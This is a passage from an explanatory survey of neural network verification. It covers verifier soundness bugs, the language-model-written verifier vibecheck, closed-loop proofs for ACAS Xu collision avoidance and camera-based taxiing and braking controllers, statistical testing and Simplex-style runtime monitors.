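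Marabou reported five violations that don't exist, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT reported none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. Some of their labels also depend on numerical computation. For 22 polynomial networks, they checked robustness by searching from 50 random starting points, which can miss a counterexample. The solver that computed the exact distances also rounds.

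When they instead set the perturbation above the exact distance, so that a counterexample had to exist, they found a false-proof bug in an open-source verifier, which they don't name. On robustness queries, one of the verifier's routines checked the rival classes in turn but returned only the result for the last. If the second class could score higher than the correct one but the last could not, the verifier returned "proved". The developers have fixed this bug too.

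### vibecheck

Soundness is a more pressing question for Bak's newest verifier, vibecheck. He and Doug Wehbe created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call the tool "vibe-coded", meaning that they instructed a language model to write the code instead of writing it themselves. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer solving with a branch and bound solver for graphics cards that they describe as "maybe new".

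In 2026 vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 regular instances and had no recorded incorrect results. Bak is also one of the competition's general chairs, but the organizers run every tool through the same automated pipeline and publish the result files and scoring scripts.

Anyone can check the 1,161 counterexamples that vibecheck found by running the network on each input and seeing whether the property fails, so it hardly matters who or what wrote the code. But the reliability of its 1,947 proofs depends on the verifier, and the competition could expose a false proof only if another tool supplied a counterexample.

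Fairly few instances seriously test this. A verifier that begins with a brief search for counterexamples, like SuperSimple's, would settle most false properties without attempting a proof. α,β-CROWN found 175 more counterexamples in the regular track than SuperSimple did, so such a search can miss at least 175 false properties. A tool with badly broken proof code would probably have "proved" some of them, and vibecheck has no such error on record.

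This is good evidence against gross faults on the types of network in the benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence against a bug like the one in auto_LiRPA, which had no effect until someone built a pooling layer with unusual settings. α,β-CROWN was already a leading verifier when Zhou and colleagues found that bug. Agreement between vibecheck and α,β-CROWN gives some further reassurance, but vibecheck uses α,β-CROWN's technique of tuning slopes, so the two could share a mistake in the method. The organizers check counterexamples in one version of ONNX Runtime, so a clean record doesn't establish that a proof still holds with another device's rounding.

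### Proofs that another program can check

Ladner and colleagues have a longer-term goal that would reduce the need to trust any verifier: tools would have to supply a checkable proof with each "proved" answer, just as they now supply an input with each "violated" one. For ReLU networks, such proofs can consist of simple arithmetic. Suppose that one case of a branch and bound search could contain a counterexample only if

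x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0.5.

Adding the last two inequalities gives x + y ≥ 1.5, which contradicts the first, so the case contains no counterexample. By Farkas' lemma, whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction like this one. The verifier can record the weights for each case, and a much smaller program can repeat the sums using exact fractions. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built an independent checker of this kind for Marabou's proofs.

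The proofs can be long, because a search with hundreds of thousands of cases needs a contradiction for each. Zhou and colleagues add that existing proof-producing methods are specific to particular verifiers and can't check the answers of most others. Proofs would be especially useful for vibecheck, since users could accept them without trusting code that a language model wrote. But if a proof assumed exact arithmetic, users would still have to show separately that rounding in the deployed network can't break the property.

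## Case studies: from a proved network to a safe aircraft

An aircraft can still collide even if its network satisfies an open-loop property. Property 3, for example, requires some turn when an intruder is close and dead ahead. In its input set, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so at the same altitude they meet in less than a second. The sharpest turn the networks can command, 3 degrees per second, moves an aircraft about 22 feet sideways in that time. A network could therefore satisfy property 3 on every input, and all of these encounters would still end in a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet.

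Bak and Tran (2022) give two reasons why open-loop properties can't establish collision avoidance in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Safety depends on how the aircraft responds to a turn command, and the system issues an advisory every second, so it may change its advice later. Bak had already worked on an evaluation of ten closed-loop scenarios using five of the 45 networks. The verifiers NNV and nnenum proved all ten, but only for limited uncertainty about the starting state. Bak calls that study "both a positive result and a negative result" in Stony Brook University's *Verifying Neural Networks to Avoid Air-to-Air Collisions*, because it also showed how poorly the approach scaled. He and Hoang-Dung Tran, then at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, next tried to cover every speed and approach angle in the networks' operating range.

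### Searching backward from a collision

The analysis makes several assumptions that favor the system:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight.

Bak and Tran accept that a real system must cope with worse conditions, but argue that it should at least be safe under these. They also check for collisions only once a second.

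They changed the system before verifying it. Their version rounds the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds to a grid before running the network, so every state in a grid cell gets the same advisory. The search then runs backward in time:

1. Cover all the collision states with small sets. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, this takes 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. At a constant turn rate, the positions and velocities obey a linear equation, ẋ = Ax, so stepping back one second means multiplying by the matrix e⁻ᴬ. A star set represents the result exactly.
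3. Run the network on each grid cell that this earlier set touches, once for each of the five advisories that could have come before. Keep the cells where the output is the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from those cells until none are left, or until one lies more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) from the intruder. The system is inactive beyond that distance, so such a cell is the start of a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

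The search is sound in the sense that if it runs out of cells from every set, the rounded system is safe. If it reaches a valid start, Bak and Tran replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, Bak and Tran halve one of the grid spacings and search again.

"Complete" means that this refinement eventually either proves a rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original one. The main argument concerns a small ball of starting states that all receive the same advisories and all end in a collision. Each second of motion is invertible, so the resulting collision states fill a region with nonzero volume, and a fine enough grid will place a whole set inside it. Because a proof covers only the rounded system, the method can never prove the original system safe.

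### The collisions

The full proof attempt failed within a minute. Bak and Tran found collisions in the original system, including these four:

- **Turning too late.** The aircraft flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system commanded a right turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the two still came within 309 feet.
- **Turning into the intruder's path.** A fast intruder approached from behind an aircraft flying at 114 feet per second. From the starting positions and speeds, they would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if both had flown straight. The system turned the aircraft back across the intruder's path, and they came within 254 feet.
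- **A fast aircraft.** At 964 feet per second, the aircraft kept turning right until it was 498.5 feet from the intruder, just inside the limit, at the moment they lost vertical separation.
- **A slow intruder.** The intruder flew at only 390 feet per second in an encounter lasting 159 seconds. As its bearing passed directly behind the aircraft, the network's input jumped from −180 to +180 degrees and the advice switched from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

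The second case is the most troubling, since the system caused a collision that would not otherwise have happened. A longer range might be enough to fix the first, but that would probably mean retraining the networks.

These networks are compressed versions of an early prototype, made for research, so the result doesn't show that any deployed collision avoidance system is unsafe. It also doesn't show whether the fault lies in the networks or in the lookup table used to train them, because the search covered only the networks.

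Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved the rounded system safe on a finer grid, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. When they tried to extend the proof down to 950 feet per second, they found the collision at 964. Even the lower limit of the proved range, about 590 knots, is faster than an airliner cruises.

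The proof checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross a circle 1,000 feet wide between checks, so the proof doesn't strictly rule out a near collision in that time. Bak and Tran write that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

### A camera in the loop

ACAS Xu networks take five numbers as input, each with a clear physical meaning. A controller that steers by camera is harder to specify, because nobody has a mathematical description of every image the camera might produce.

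In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) studied an aircraft that taxis at 5 meters per second using a camera on its right wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the center line and its heading error θ, and the controller sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. To prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, they divided the possible values of p and θ into 128 × 128 cells and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach from each.

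Earlier work on this system assumed one steering command per second. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues varied the rate and also analyzed a controller that steers continuously:

| Steering updates | Share of cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, with wider error bounds | 83% |

A faster controller normally performs better because it corrects errors sooner, but its proved region is smaller because of the method of proof. At every step, the analysis treats a cell as entirely reachable if the aircraft can reach any part of it, so more steps per second add more overestimation.

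*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives a severe example of this problem in an emergency braking system. The cells are 60 centimeters long, and the controller acts 20 times a second. A car moving at 0.3 meters per second travels 1.5 centimeters in one step, which is enough to touch the next cell. The analysis then treats all of that cell as reachable, including its far end, and the same error occurs at the next step. After about five seconds, the analysis allows the car to have moved 60 meters and hit the obstacle. With this one-step analysis, Cai and colleagues could not prove any state safe for their convolutional controller.

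Chaining three control steps into one large network and rounding outward only at the end gave better results, proving 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulations had already found collisions from 3,463 cells, which left 38.7% undecided. Slowing the controller from 20 to 5 updates per second made it much easier to verify. The undecided share fell to 3.5%, although simulations found 4.4% more unsafe cells.

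For continuous steering, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues instead replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin. Standard tools for differential equations can then follow the aircraft without dividing its motion into control steps. If the aircraft could leave the region where the formula applied, they enlarged the region and fitted a new formula.

The 84% depends on those error margins being wide enough. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to check them with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but the tools timed out or crashed on about 80% of the cells, even when α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours. In the cells where the tools gave an answer, most margins held and a few were about 5% too small. Widening all the margins by 10% reduced the proved share only to 83%, but the tools still couldn't confirm the margins for most of the state space.

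### What a simulated camera leaves open

Both studies replace the camera with a conditional generative adversarial network, an image generator trained to produce the view from a given position. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network whose inputs are the vehicle's state and a few numbers that vary the scene. The taxiing model uses two such numbers, each between −0.8 and 0.8. To keep verification manageable, the researchers who first built this taxiing model shrank the 200 × 360 color images to 8 × 16 grayscale pixels and used a small generator.

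A proof then covers every image that this generator can produce. It doesn't cover a wet runway, glare or a tire mark unless the generator can reproduce the effect closely enough, and the proof doesn't show that it can. A failure found this way may also be an artifact, since the real camera might never produce the image that caused it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the generator "does not guarantee safety in the real world", but argue that the method still goes beyond simulation and testing.

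Larger generators would make the images more realistic but the proofs harder. The transformer version in the braking study had 24 times as many output pixels as the taxiing model, but Cai and colleagues still write that "scalability is not yet solved".

### The state of closed-loop proofs

Scale limits closed-loop verification even without a camera. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call scale "the central obstacle" in *Closing the Loop*. Their tool, CLIPPER, applies branch and bound to the network and the physical system together. They tested it on 12 instances from the 2025 competition for such systems. The specifications hold in eight of these, and CLIPPER proved six. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five tools they compared it with could handle the other two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft.

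These tools follow the system for a fixed number of steps, at most 50 in this test. A different approach gives guarantees for unlimited time and makes open-loop verification useful again. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes a method called VerSAILLE, which starts with a set of control actions that a theorem prover has shown to be safe forever and derives from them a property of the network alone. Unlike Property 3, this property comes with a proof that any network satisfying it inherits the guarantee. VerSAILLE's developers have demonstrated the method on airborne collision avoidance.

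### Changing the system to make it provable

In *CAREER*, the abstract of his 2023–2028 project for the US National Science Foundation, Bak writes that superior performance "99.9% of the time may still be unacceptable" in systems that act on the physical world. A controller that decides once a second with a 0.1% error rate would make a wrong decision about every 17 minutes. He proposes replacing the AI component with an approximation that performs similarly but is easier to verify.

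Rounding is his main way to do this. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put a rounding step in front of a trained network, so that proving an open-loop property only required running the network on a finite list of inputs. Bak and Tran extended the idea to closed loops by rounding the state of the whole system. The approach works for networks of any size and layer type. It also avoids the mismatch between exact and floating-point arithmetic inside the network, provided the aircraft runs the network the same way the verifier does. The geometric calculations still use floating point. Bak and Tran think the approach could appeal to certifiers because a rounded network behaves like a large lookup table.

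However, the number of cases multiplies with every input. Five inputs with 100 values each give 10 billion combinations. An 8 × 16 image with only two values per pixel would give 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Bak's project poster therefore limits the goal to control networks "with small numbers of inputs". Rounding also usually makes the controller slightly worse.

### Testing and probabilistic guarantees

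Testing requires no change to the system and no simplified camera, and it can include sensor noise and maneuvering intruders. To see what testing would have found, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches with the vertical separation shrinking. The first group averaged 17 collisions per batch and the second 0.07. In the first group, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search had found a collision at 882. In the second group, the corresponding speeds were 343 and 964.

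Random tests can support a probabilistic guarantee. If n independent runs all succeed, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 3/n the chance of seeing no failure is about e⁻³, or 5%. At least 93 of the 100 batches with shrinking vertical separation must have contained no collision, and each of those would have supported the claim that fewer than one encounter in 500,000 ends in a collision. That claim is true and compatible with the collisions that Bak and Tran found. But it applies only to encounters drawn in the same way as the tests, and the speeds and angles in real traffic aren't uniformly random.

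A rate may still be the more useful measure, since no system can prevent every collision. Bak points out in the Stony Brook University article that a faster hostile intruder can always turn toward the aircraft. Evaluations of collision avoidance systems therefore often compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can do well by that measure and still cause some collisions, as in the encounter where it turned an aircraft into the intruder's path.

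### Monitors with a safe fallback

Engineers can check a controller's commands during operation instead of proving it safe in advance. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks an unverified controller and switches to a verified backup before the system becomes unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, whose backup is a predefined roll and pull. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasizes that the backup can be much less capable than the main controller.

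A provably safe backup can be hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), which Bak co-wrote, removes the need for one. The main controller proposes a command, and an unverified backup extends it into a full plan that ends in a state that is safe forever, such as all aircraft flying away from one another. The monitor simulates this plan and, if it is safe, stores it and executes its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the last plan that passed. The system always has a safe plan stored, so it stays safe whatever the two controllers do.

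They used the ACAS Xu networks as the backup controller in a detailed simulation of F-16s, whose main controller steered every aircraft toward the center of a circle. With three aircraft, the networks on their own let two come within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor, which required 1,500 feet of separation, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen. The networks still had the same flaws, but the monitor rejected plans in which those flaws would have brought aircraft too close together.

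The guarantee requires an initial safe plan and an accurate model of the aircraft. In this test the monitor controlled all fifteen aircraft, so there was no independent intruder. Computing speed also limits how far ahead the system can simulate. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. On one processor, that leaves time to simulate about 110 seconds ahead for a single aircraft but only about 7 seconds for fifteen. Mehmood and colleagues describe their method as turning a safety problem into a performance optimization problem.

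### From a verified network to a verified program

The closed-loop studies connect a network to a physical system. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that further gaps exist between the requirement a user has in mind, the network and the software that finally runs. Their coauthors include Taylor Johnson, who chairs VNN-COMP with Bak, and Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.

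One gap is that the competition's specification format, VNN-LIB, can refer to only one network at a time, so it can't express a property of a system that switches among 45 networks. The format also has no formally defined meaning, so it's impossible to prove that a tool interprets it correctly.

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the gap between real-world quantities and the numbers a network receives. If a program encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, a verifier will usually consider every value in between, and may report a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer. Proving something about the whole program also requires proving that the network's property carries over through the encoding and then through the surrounding code.

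The implementation gap is the difference between the network file the verifier reads and the code the device executes. Besides rounding, Cordeiro and colleagues point to unverified file conversions and software that rearranges a network to make it run faster. They list five features that would help close these gaps, including precise specifications and checkable proofs. No existing tool has all five, and α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, has none. For the long term, they propose a single programming language in which developers could write the network, its specification and the proof.

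In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes using powerful networks only to discover algorithms. AI would then rewrite the algorithms as conventional code, with a machine-checked proof that the code meets a human-written specification, and this code would be deployed instead of the network. He reports that this kind of code generation succeeds 27% to 82% of the time, depending on the programming language. For a camera-based controller, however, someone would still have to specify what counts as a runway in an image.
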